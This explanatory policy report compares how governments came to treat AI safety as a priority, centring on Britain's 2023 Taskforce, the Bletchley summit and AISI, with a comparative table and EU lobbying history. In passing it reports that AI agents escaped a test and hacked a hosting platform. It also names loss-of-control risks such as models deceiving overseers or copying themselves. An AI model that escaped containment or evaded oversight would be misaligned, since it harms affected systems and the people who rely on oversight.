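# Why AI safety became a national priority in some states and not in others

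## What it means for AI safety to be a national priority

Around 2023, governments began to treat catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter for their leaders. Before then, the possibility concerned mostly researchers and a few philanthropists, while ministries handled AI as a question of industrial policy, privacy or discrimination. Some states have since founded institutes to test the most capable models, passed laws on the companies that build them, or brought the subject to the head of government. Others have ranked AI safety below growth, access to the technology or independence from foreign suppliers.

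In November 2026, Britain and the United States gave AI safety very different levels of priority. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and that he wanted an agreement among the G20 group of large economies when Britain hosts its summit in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, ABC News had reported that the American government's testing body had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, which no national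 statute in Britain or the United States does.

Where AI companies are based does not explain the difference in any simple way. The United States is home to most of the leading companies but spends the least of the three on a body to examine their products.

### Safety, ethics and security

In this report, AI safety means the effort to prevent severe harm from AI systems, whether from misuse, accidents, or loss of human control. Misuse is the most familiar source. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says the head of Britain's domestic intelligence service, MI5, has described hostile actors' interest in AI for planning attacks and for biological weapons. Until recently, loss of control sounded like science fiction to many officials. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*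 (2026) defines it as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. Most of the policy concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

AI ethics centres on bias, privacy and rights. Its concerns include recruitment systems that mark down women and police cameras that misidentify black faces more often than white ones, even if nobody fears a catastrophe from them. AI ethics and AI safety share some methods, such as testing models, and compete for the same ministers' attention.

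AI security has two meanings. Engineers use the term for protecting a model against theft or tampering. Governments increasingly use it for defending the state against people who would use AI as a weapon. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI under either name) in February 2025. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, reported that the British case for action treated frontier AI as "a question of national security". This second meaning overlaps with safety on misuse, but it need not cover a system that goes wrong with no enemy involved.

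Which states count as adopters depends on whether the test is ethics, security or the word "safety" itself. If the test is ethics, the EU leads and Brazil looks like an early mover, since the AI bill its Senate passed in December 2024 centres on the rights of people affected by AI systems. If the test is security, the United States and China both qualify, because each has agencies working on hostile uses of AI. Counting only institutions with "safety" in their names is a poor test. It would exclude the American testing body, which dropped the word from its name in 2025 but still tests models, and it would count India's AI Safety Institute in full, although the programme that houses it also funds work on bias and privacy. The Chinese *anquan* and the German *Sicherheit* can each mean either safety or security, so an English reader can take either meaning from the same official sentence.

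It makes sense to classify governments by what they do. A government that works to prevent severe harm from advanced AI counts as pursuing AI safety, whatever it calls the work, and one that works only to stop hostile users counts in part.

A safety institute is a state-backed technical organisation, whatever it is called, that tests advanced AI models and advises government. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, lists three functions for such bodies: evaluating systems, doing basic research, and passing information between governments, companies and academics. Most of them are modelled on the British institute, which is best known for testing models before their developers release them. The EU's AI Office, unlike the British institute, is a regulator that can demand information and apply sanctions. For that reason the think tank CFG argued in 2024, in *The global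 AI safety institute network, explained*, that the Office is not really a safety institute. CFG doubted that companies would confide in an office that could also punish them.

### How a problem reaches the agenda

Every government faces more problems than its leaders can think about, and the national agenda is the short list that they are giving serious attention. The best-known account in political science of how a problem gets onto that list is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers in Washington over four years, mostly about health and transport. He concluded that the process is much less orderly than the textbook sequence of noticing a problem, looking for solutions and picking the best.

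Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem because a statistic worsens or a disaster strikes. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years and before anybody in power wants them, and the proposals that survive look workable, affordable and acceptable. The political stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. An issue rises on the agenda when the streams meet in what Kingdon called a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and willing politicians coincide. Somebody usually has to join the streams while the window is open. Kingdon called this person a policy entrepreneur, someone who commits time, money or reputation to getting an idea adopted.

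One of Kingdon's own cases illustrates the parts. In 1970 the Nixon administration faced rising costs in Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, and wanted its own health initiative. Paul Ellwood, a Minnesota physician, favoured paying medical groups a fixed sum per patient in advance, an arrangement some groups had used for decades. He proposed it to administration officials under a new name, the health maintenance organisation, and in 1973 Congress passed an act to promote it. Rising costs were the problem, prepayment was the existing proposal, the administration's desire for an initiative was the politics, and Ellwood was the entrepreneur.

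Kingdon based his account on one country, with a weak party system and a legislature open to outsiders. When Nikolaos Zahariadis later applied it to privatisation in Britain and France, he had to give much more weight to the governing party's ideology. Policy windows are also much easier to identify in hindsight than in advance, so the model can describe almost any success. It is still useful for comparing states on AI because it narrows the range of likely explanations. ChatGPT appeared to everybody at once in 2022, and a famous scientist's warning can be read in Brasília as easily as in London. If the problem stream was much the same everywhere, the differences must lie mainly in the available proposals, the politicians in office, and how officials in each capital interpreted what they saw.

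Advocacy networks and policy entrepreneurs both help move the streams. An advocacy network is a set of researchers, funders, think tanks and officials who share a view of a problem and press it on government. A policy entrepreneur may belong to such a network or act alone.

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that pushes a problem onto the agenda. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. By 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, had asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments from companies were still sufficient, in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Such an event raises a question for a government but does not determine how, or whether, the government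 will answer it.

Policy diffusion is the spread of a policy from state to state through learning, competition, pressure or imitation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts bodies like AISI in ten other countries, often set up with British help. Many of these bodies belong to an international network. This looks like diffusion, but governments that react separately to the same news will also act at about the same time, so similar dates prove little without some evidence of contact.

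### Four signs

Attention is hard to measure from outside. Four signs, taken together, give a fair idea of whether a state treats AI safety as a priority:

1. Its strategy names severe risks from advanced AI.
2. It has a dedicated body with staff and money.
3. Its law imposes duties on frontier developers.
4. Its head of government spends time on the subject.

Of these, mentioning AI safety in a strategy takes the least effort, but it still has some value. When the Cabinet Office announced in October 2026 that it would consider loss of control in a bill to protect hospitals and utilities, it gave officials a reason to work on the risk and gave members of parliament a commitment they could hold ministers to.

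Money is a better test, but the figures need careful reading because they cover different periods and different work. In 2024 CFG put the initial investment at £100 million for the British institute, $10 million for the American one for 2024/25, €46.5 million for the EU's AI Office, 50 million Canadian dollars for Canada's institute, and 50 million Singapore dollars, granted in 2022, for the research centre that became Singapore's. Canada's sum is spread over five years, so its annual funding is roughly at the American level or a little below, and the EU's must also fund a regulator. Budgets also don't show whether posts have been filled. More than a hundred days after its launch, the AI Office still had no head for its AI safety unit, whereas the British institute had recruited several senior researchers from leading laboratories by a comparable point.

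A law counts only if it is in force and binds the companies at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to publish descriptions of their models, keep a framework for managing risk, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), and Senate talks had also stalled, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). The federal government instead has a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which the White House finalised in August but had not published a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework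 for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Britain shows why the body and the law need separate columns. AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked the leading laboratories in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Despite its large budget and excellent staff, its main work depended on the goodwill of foreign companies and a foreign government. The British government has since moved to change this by tabling an amendment on AI incidents to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October, as Telecompaper noted in *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause as a power to inspect AI companies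 anywhere in the world and test their products. Smith is a critic of the clause, and the power may look different in scope once ministers have had to defend it.

The time a leader gives to AI safety is the sign closest to what Kingdon meant by an agenda, because a prime minister's time is limited. On 28 November Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the leading developers. On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to him about the risks (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and on 30 November he quoted their letter to the committee. This sign is also the easiest to misread, because many leaders give a lot of time to AI, for example in speeches about data centres, but very little to safety.

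### Fourteen governments in late 2026

In the table, "partly" in the first column means official strategy mentions severe risks only briefly or covers only one kind, usually misuse. Years show when a measure was taken or, for Germany's institute, the date of the latest firm information. The last column is the least certain because it is based on what leaders do in public.

| | Strategy names severe risks | Dedicated body | Law binding frontier developers | Head of government's time |
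|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Yes, including loss of control | Yes: AISI, roughly $80m a year | No; clause tabled October 2026 | Yes |
| US | Partly: cyber and weapons risks | Partly: CAISSI, $10m a year, no permanent head | No federal statute; state laws in California and New York | Partly: asked companies for a voluntary pact |
| China | Yes, including loss of control | Partly: an association of existing institutes (2025) | Partly: registration and content rules for public services | Yes, alongside development |
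| France | Partly: national-security risks | Partly: an institute that coordinates existing laboratories (2025) | Yes, through the EU | Partly: hosted the 2025 summit, with investment to the fore |
| Germany | Partly | None as of 2024 | Yes, through the EU | No clear sign |
| EU | Yes, as "systemic risk" | Yes: AI Office, also a regulator | Yes, since August 2025 | Partly: competitiveness has gained ground |
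| Japan | Partly | Yes (2024) | No: the 2025 AI act has no penalties | Partly: chairs an AI headquarters, mainly for promotion |
| South Korea | Partly | Yes (2024) | Yes, since January 2026 | Partly: chairs an AI committee, mainly for growth |
| Singapore | Partly | Yes (2024) | No; voluntary frameworks | Partly: mainly for adoption |
| Canada | Partly | Yes (2024) | No; a bill lapsed in January 2025 | No clear sign |
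| Australia | Partly | Yes (announced 2025) | No | No clear sign |
| India | Partly | Partly: a network of universities and institutes (2025) | No; voluntary guidelines | Partly: hosted the 2026 summit, on access and development |
| Brazil | No | No | Bill passed the Senate, December 2024 | No clear sign |
| UAE | No | No | No | No: mainly investment |

No government has an unqualified yes in all four columns. Britain and the EU come closest, with three each. Britain lacks the law, and the EU lacks the sustained attention of its most senior politician, who is not a head of government in the ordinary sense. The United States has no unqualified yes, despite the volume of American debate. But the signs measure priority rather than influence, and a modest testing arrangement in the country where the developers are based may reduce risk more than a generous one elsewhere.

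Some entries are weak evidence of national choice. Germany has binding law on frontier developers because it belongs to the EU, and it might not have passed the same rules alone. Institutes are much more common than laws because they are cheap, they offend few companies, and a government can found one without a vote in parliament. Any explanation therefore has to account for the kind of commitment a state made as well as whether it made one.

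Six competing explanations address why AI safety became a national priority in some states and not in others. Each gives a different main cause, but more than one may hold in the same country.

- The network explanation credits a small group of researchers, funders and officials who brought a worked-out idea to a receptive leader, with Britain in 2023 as its main case.
- According to the industry explanation, governments weigh safety against the prospects of their own AI companies, and France and Germany resisted strict rules because they had, or hoped to have, companies to protect.
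- The imitation explanation holds that many governments founded institutes because others had done so, and because international summits made it awkward to arrive without one.
- On the state-apparatus explanation, existing security and control agencies take up AI risk as an extension of the work they already do, as in China.
- The development explanation starts from national wealth and position: governments that are trying to catch up, or to secure a place in the new industry, put access and growth ahead of distant catastrophes, and India, Brazil and the UAE are its cases.
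- The events explanation puts alarming incidents first, and predicts that attention will rise after each of them, with the United States between 2023 and 2026 as the hardest test.

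## Britain in 2023 and the role of a small network of advisers

Britain in 2023 is the strongest case for the network explanation. In a white paper on AI regulation at the end of March, ministers called specific action on models like the one behind ChatGPT "premature". About eleven weeks later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, told a technology conference in London that leading on AI also meant leading on AI safety. By 2 November he had hosted an international summit on AI safety and launched the AI Safety Institute. Britain had no election, attack or AI accident in those months that could explain the change. Under the network explanation, the change came from the advisers around Sunak.

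### Before ChatGPT

Academics in Britain were worrying about extreme risks from AI long before officials were. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the case at length in *Superintelligence* in 2014. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) shows that Parliament and Whitehall spent the following years on bias, privacy and social media. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2018 that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines, although it also suggested that Britain hold a global summit on AI by the end of 2019. Boris Johnson warned the UN General Assembly about "pink-eyed terminators" in 2019, but no policy followed. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman write as insiders, since they work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that belongs to the network of advisers.

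AI safety gained a minor place in official policy with the National AI Strategy of 2021, which was mostly a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". Towards the end, the government wrote that it took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that matches people at most intellectual work and pursues aims its makers did not intend. The strategy proposed further study but created no new body to do it. The following year ministers asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". At that point Britain would have partly met the first of the four signs of priority and none of the others.

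In April 2023 the Sunak government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models that underlie products such as ChatGPT. The money was for "sovereign capabilities" and the wide adoption of safe and reliable models, and ministers hoped it would help make Britain a science and technology superpower by 2030. This was mainly an industrial measure, which treated safety as a quality that a good product should have. The advisers who later turned the Taskforce towards catastrophic risk therefore had to persuade a prime minister to change the purpose of an existing budget, which was much easier than persuading the Treasury to fund a laboratory to study catastrophes.

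### March to June 2023

In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. The signatories included Stuart Russell, a prominent British computer scientist, and Ian Hogarth, a London technology investor. In April Hogarth argued in a *Financial Times* essay that governments could and should slow the race between AI companies. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a British pioneer of deep learning, resigned from Google so that he could speak freely about the risks.

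On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), they first discussed the opportunities for the British economy, and Sunak then surprised his visitors by turning to the risks. Each of them agreed to give the government access to new models before release. The official summary listed "existential threats" among the topics. Six days later the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, released a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and all three of Sunak's visitors signed it.

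Accounts of the meeting differ. Two people with knowledge of it told TIME that Sunak asked the executives why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which must be the statement published on 30 May, after the meeting. He may have seen it early, or people may since have merged two events from the same few days. The origin of the summit is also uncertain. TIME reported that Sunak invited the executives to a summit that Britain was planning, but Ritchie and colleagues, drawing on later reporting by Politico, write that the executives argued that Britain could lead one. If Politico's version is right, the companies helped to choose the forum in which governments would discuss them. Sunak's recollection in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) focuses on the executives' admission that the pace of development had surprised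 even them.

In June Sunak announced the summit and made the companies' promise of access public. On 13 June Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, published a joint report urging the government to move much faster. Later that month the government appointed Hogarth, who had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, to chair the Taskforce, its main AI programme. The Taskforce's work shifted from adoption to safety.

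### Who carried the idea

Matt Clifford comes closest to Kingdon's policy entrepreneur. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in people starting technology companies, and he chaired ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research. He was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies. Clifford writes that he led the design of the Taskforce, and TIME dates his involvement to spring 2023. Later that year he took about ten weeks away from his company to represent the prime minister in negotiations before the summit, alongside Jonathan Black, a civil servant on leave at Oxford.

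Henry de Zoete, who now helps to run AISI, was the prime minister's adviser on AI. In 2023 he led the work on both the institute and the summit, according to the UK government's *Henry De Zoete*. His background was in politics and consumer business. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, reports that he advised Michael Gove at the education department, then served as digital director of Vote Leave, the main campaign for Brexit, and worked closely with Dominic Cummings in both jobs. Cummings had argued for years that government needed small expert teams with direct access to the prime minister. De Zoete knew how to build such a team and defend it in Whitehall, which few AI researchers could have done.

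Hogarth contributed technical contacts and a public position. He had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the government. The Star puts the company's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and possibly $900 billion by May 2026, so the sale cost him a great deal. Under him, the Taskforce recruited researchers from universities and AI companies. It also recruited an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, and the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

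Officials did much of the practical work. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a policy adviser in the technology department, worked on the summit, AISI and a national computing resource for AI research. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reports that Clifford and Hogarth both publicly gave him a large share of the credit when he left in August 2024. Rajkumar had joined the government before ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that the work was not done only by people newly brought in from outside.

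GovAI supplied the concept of "frontier AI regulation", which Markus Anderljung and a large group of co-authors argued for in 2023. Governments could focus on a handful of the most powerful models, identified by the enormous computing power needed to train them, and leave most companies alone. This suited Sunak, whose white paper had promised a light touch for business, because it let him keep that promise while taking extreme risks seriously. By the autumn the Foundation Model Taskforce had become the Frontier AI Taskforce.

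The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, gave the programme political cover from both main parties and an argument about how government should organise it. In the June report *A New National Purpose*, Blair and Hague (2023) called for the Taskforce to report directly to the prime minister and for a national laboratory, Sentinel, to research and test safe AI. They also pointed out that official advisers had missed the importance of large language models until ChatGPT was headline news. The report came out after the Downing Street meeting, so it cannot have started the change of course. The government also took only part of the advice. Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to become the "brain" of a British and eventually an international regulator, but AISI has no regulatory role.

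Any influence philanthropic funders had on decisions in Downing Street was indirect, through the people whose careers they supported. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had for years been the largest funder of work on AI safety, and its grants supported both GovAI and the Center for AI Safety. Such grants kept specialists working on proposals when no government wanted them, much as Kingdon described. The Taskforce itself was publicly funded.

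### What Downing Street could do that a department could not

Sunak's advisers modelled the AI Taskforce on the successful Vaccine Taskforce. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, chaired the Vaccine Taskforce in 2020, reported directly to the prime minister and signed contracts for several Covid vaccines before anyone knew which would work. The AI Taskforce copied its outside chair, early funding and mix of specialists and officials. Ministers promised it the same "agility and delegated authority" in the UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. But Bingham was buying vaccines from companies that wanted to sell them, whereas Hogarth needed to inspect products that companies had no obligation to show him.

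Sunak's rank as prime minister helped the government secure a promise of access to unreleased AI models. A department can request access by letter, but Sunak met three chief executives in person, and they agreed before the details had been settled. When officials negotiated those details, they asked for the weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, because these would allow a much deeper inspection. The companies refused because they regarded the weights as their most valuable property, and giving them to one government would make it harder to refuse others. According to TIME, the government dropped the request once it became clear that its planned tests would work through a chat interface, and officials privately admitted that they should never have asked. In an important concession, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the government's tests, so their staff could not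 study the questions and adjust the models to pass.

A prime minister could also depart from a policy that his own government had published only weeks before. In the white paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had committed to governing the uses of AI through existing regulators and leaving the underlying models alone for the time being. Its officials would have found it awkward to argue the opposite by June. Sunak avoided this problem by leaving the white paper in force for ordinary uses of AI and treating frontier models separately.

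Some decisions needed Sunak's authority because they involved several departments. Testing whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon requires classified knowledge, so the intelligence agencies had to help. Prominent Conservatives objected publicly to inviting China to the summit, but Sunak overrode them because his team thought an agreement without China would mean much less. The government also promised to keep the Taskforce's funding at the same level until the end of the decade, years beyond the existing spending review, as the senior official Emran Mian told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

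The department was still indispensable because it housed the Taskforce and its civil servants did most of the diplomatic preparation. Clifford told the same committee that he had been struck by the depth of talent there.

### Bletchley Park and the founding of AISI

The AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories recognised that frontier AI carries particular risks, above all in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and agreed to work together on them. Clifford told the committee that the declaration was the first shared statement of what frontier AI is, which governments had disagreed about before the negotiations. The declaration is not binding, and Clifford described it as a communiqué that placed no formal obligations on signatories beyond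 having signed in public.

The governments also agreed to commission a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, chaired by Bengio and loosely modelled on the work of the UN's climate panel. At a smaller meeting on the second day, which Sunak chaired and to which he did not invite China, nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford told MPs that the companies could in theory abandon this agreement the next day.

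ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, later interviewed Clifford about the design of the summit. He described limited agreement across the whole world and deeper agreement among Western countries. He had expected resistance when he visited Beijing during the preparations, but found that he was "pushing on an open door". The researchers he met there grouped the risks much as a post on an effective altruist forum might have, so the network's vocabulary had evidently spread beyond its members. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider preventing human extinction a top priority.

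Sunak launched AISI on the second day of the summit. The new institute was the Taskforce on a permanent footing, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. Its mission, in UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Its early tests were to cover four areas:

- abilities that could help an attacker, for example in cybercrime or biological weapons;
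- harm to society, including bias, manipulation and damage to democracy;
- the strength of a model's safeguards against people who try to break them;
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human overseers or copying itself without permission.

The government said AISI would not regulate, would not certify any system as safe and would have no say over whether a company released a model.

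Outside opinion was mostly favourable. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* notes that nobody could have counted on concrete results beforehand. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, calls the summit a very good idea and well executed, apart from Sunak's "silly decision" to interview Elon Musk in public afterwards. The Labour opposition complained that the government had done too little. Peter Kyle, the shadow technology minister, called Sunak an "inaction man" and demanded binding requirements for the companies that built the most powerful models.

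### The charge of capture

Critics also complained that the wrong people had chosen the subject. In September 2023 Politico ran an article entitled *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, which traced the new emphasis on extinction to people and ideas from effective altruism. The following month campaigners published research into the backgrounds of the Taskforce's members in The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023) and Byline Times (2023). They found adherents of effective altruism and possible conflicts of interest, and they blamed the combined influence of the movement and the large technology companies for a summit about a "far-off apocalypse". On this view the companies stood to gain because politicians who focused on extinction paid less attention to the harm existing products were already doing to people.

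Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues made a more careful academic version of this criticism in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They examined how the AI safety field makes and spreads its claims through online forums, career advice, forecasting, technical research and prize competitions. They argued that several overlapping groups had merged into one community whose moral convictions and factual claims support each other. Its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations. The study was not specifically about the British government, but if its argument is right, a minister who consults experts from several of these institutions may not be getting independent opinions.

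Some critics accept that AI poses long-term risks but object to how resources are divided. The Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, for example, argues in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that effective altruism and longtermism, the related view that the distant future matters enormously, receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

People's affiliations show what they were likely to believe, but not that their beliefs were false or that they pushed something better aside. The best evidence that something was pushed aside comes from the committee hearing of 8 November, a week after the summit, when Greg Clark, the Conservative chair, questioned Mian about harms that AI was already causing. Clark asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers it needed to deal with faked videos of politicians, and Mian could not tell him. Clark also raised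 the government's standard for disclosing how public bodies use algorithms, which ministers had proposed in 2021. It was still voluntary and, by his count, had produced six reports. The King's Speech the day before had contained no AI bill, though the same government had spent the summer negotiating with two superpowers over frontier models. This shows where ministers had been spending their time, but it proves nothing about anybody's motives.

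### The replies

Clifford rejected the charge of regulatory capture before the same committee. He argued that a company building something unusually powerful should face unusual scrutiny, and that the arrangement put this burden on a few very large corporations, not on small firms. In regulatory capture, large companies normally welcome rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. He conceded that some criticisms of how closely the government had to work with the companies were reasonable.

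Mian called the supposed conflict between present harms and existential risks "massively oversold". He pointed out that several kinds of civil society groups had attended the summit and that the companies worked on bias. Clifford added that one of the summit's demonstrations had shown a model giving less ambitious advice when the wording of a question suggested that the person asking was working class. But he agreed with the critics that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk.

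The suspicions about personal interests have little support. Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares. Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic in 2025, which looked bad, but he is giving the money to charity. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, the watchdog on former ministers' jobs, found no suggestion that he had acted in office with the post in mind. According to its *Business Appointment Application* (2025), he had met the company only at the May 2023 round table and perhaps at large public events.

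Later developments have also fit the advisers' forecast better than the phrase "far-off apocalypse". By May 2026, according to The Star, AISI was finding models that could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, the kind of job that takes a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. It was easier in 2023 to argue that frontier risks were a distraction. The accusation against the companies has held up better. Sunak's government asked for the weights, which a captive government would be unlikely to do, but it gave way, and from then on officials believed that staying on good terms with the companies was more important than pressing them.

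The network clearly set the agenda. Whether that amounts to capture depends on whether the advisers were right about the risk and whether ministers could check their claims independently. In the spring of 2023 ministers had very little ability to do so, and the advisers' solution was to build a public body that could test the claims.

### Without Sunak

Sunak became prime minister in October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the timing alone doesn't show whether he or ChatGPT made AI safety a priority in Britain. Comparing him with his two immediate predecessors provides only weak evidence. Johnson knew of the concern about AI risk, and the 2021 strategy included a sentence on it, but he did nothing about it. However, he never had to respond to ChatGPT, and Liz Truss was in office for only 49 days.

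The people who worked on the programme give Sunak most of the credit. Clifford told ChinaTalk that much of what happened in 2023 followed from the prime minister's belief that he had a limited window to act and that Britain was small and nimble enough to use it. The watchdog called Sunak the "driving force" behind the summit in its letter. Clifford owed his role to Sunak, so he is not a neutral witness, but his account fits how Sunak spent his time.

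Sunak also had his own reasons to take up AI safety. Growth was weak, the government wanted to show some benefit from leaving the EU, and Britain could not match American or Chinese spending on AI models. A medium-sized country could, however, lead on safety. Many prime ministers would have seen the appeal, and any of them could have called on Hassabis, whose company is based in London. Clifford lists access to Hassabis and his team among Britain's main advantages.

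Hassabis's meeting with Keir Starmer's cabinet partly shows how a different prime minister might have responded to the same advice. Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 about whether AI was an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). In November 2024 he was the guest at a meeting of Starmer's cabinet, whose members were struggling with spending cuts, and the meeting ended in a commitment to AI itself rather than to AI safety.

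Britain would probably have had some kind of safety institute without Sunak. The Biden administration, for its own reasons, announced an American institute in the same week as AISI, along with a long executive order on AI. Labour was already calling for binding rules on the largest developers. A British institute founded in 2024, after the American one, would probably have been smaller and might have struggled to gain the same standing. That standing made AISI the only non-American organisation to receive early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

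The summit is much harder to imagine without him. It needed a leader willing to spend his own time on it and to invite China against the wishes of part of his party, and it needed to happen quickly. Clifford thought the Chinese government signed at Bletchley partly because it felt far behind at the time, and he doubted that even that limited agreement would have been possible six months later.

It is clearer what Sunak would have done without the advisers, because his government had already shown it in March 2023. He had then been in office for five months, ChatGPT had about 100 million users, and ministers still thought it too early to act on the models themselves. By June he had met the AI companies, read the warnings and put Hogarth in charge of the funding.

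## France, Germany, the EU and the pull of domestic AI companies

On 18 November 2023, sixteen days after the Bletchley summit ended, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper in which they asked their EU partners to drop binding rules on foundation models and let the companies building them regulate themselves. All three had signed the declaration from the summit, which had been about the same kind of model. France and Germany each had a young company that hoped to compete with OpenAI, while Britain's leading laboratory, DeepMind, had belonged to Google since 2014.

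According to the industry explanation, governments back safety rules that cost their own firms little and resist rules that would burden a national champion, a company ministers favour as their country's entry in a market they consider strategic. Jobs are the usual reason for protecting such a company, but they explain little here because Mistral AI, the French champion, had 22 employees. Ministers cared more about sovereignty, by which they meant not depending on American or Chinese suppliers for a technology the whole economy will use. AI Now Institute's *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024) describes how Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness treated American dominance in foundation models as a symbol of Europe's weakness. Access to ministers then turns this worry into policy, because a founder can tell them exactly what a rule would cost, while the people it would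 protect are scattered and mostly unaware of it.

If this is right, a state with a leading laboratory should prefer voluntary arrangements, though it may accept rules that its own company can afford and smaller rivals cannot. A state whose company is still trying to catch up should resist rules most, because compliance takes a larger share of a small company's budget and because the government is relying on that company for technological independence. A state with no developer can support strict rules on foreign companies at almost no cost, but it also has less reason to spend time on them.

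### The joint paper

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate AI according to how it is used. A system that sorts job applicants counts as high-risk and has to meet strict requirements, while a spam filter has to meet almost none. ChatGPT fitted this scheme badly because one model can do both jobs. In June 2023 the European Parliament therefore voted to put obligations on the developers of foundation models. Spain, then chairing the Council, where member governments negotiate, suggested stricter duties for more powerful models. The law firm Taylor Wessing reported in *AI Act at risk* (2023) that talks initially progressed on that basis, until Germany, France and Italy turned against it under pressure from their AI companies.

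The three governments argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they wanted a code of conduct under which developers would publish technical sheets on their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses. Sanctions would follow only after repeated breaches. Under this "mandatory self-regulation", as the governments called it, companies could choose whether to sign the rules, which would bind those that did, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*.

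Most of the public evidence on the lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, and from its French and German partners. They found that Aleph Alpha, a language-model company in Heidelberg, had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole cabinet at its summer retreat. In lobbying papers that the German group LobbyControl obtained, Aleph Alpha asked for rules on applications but not on models, which became the German position.

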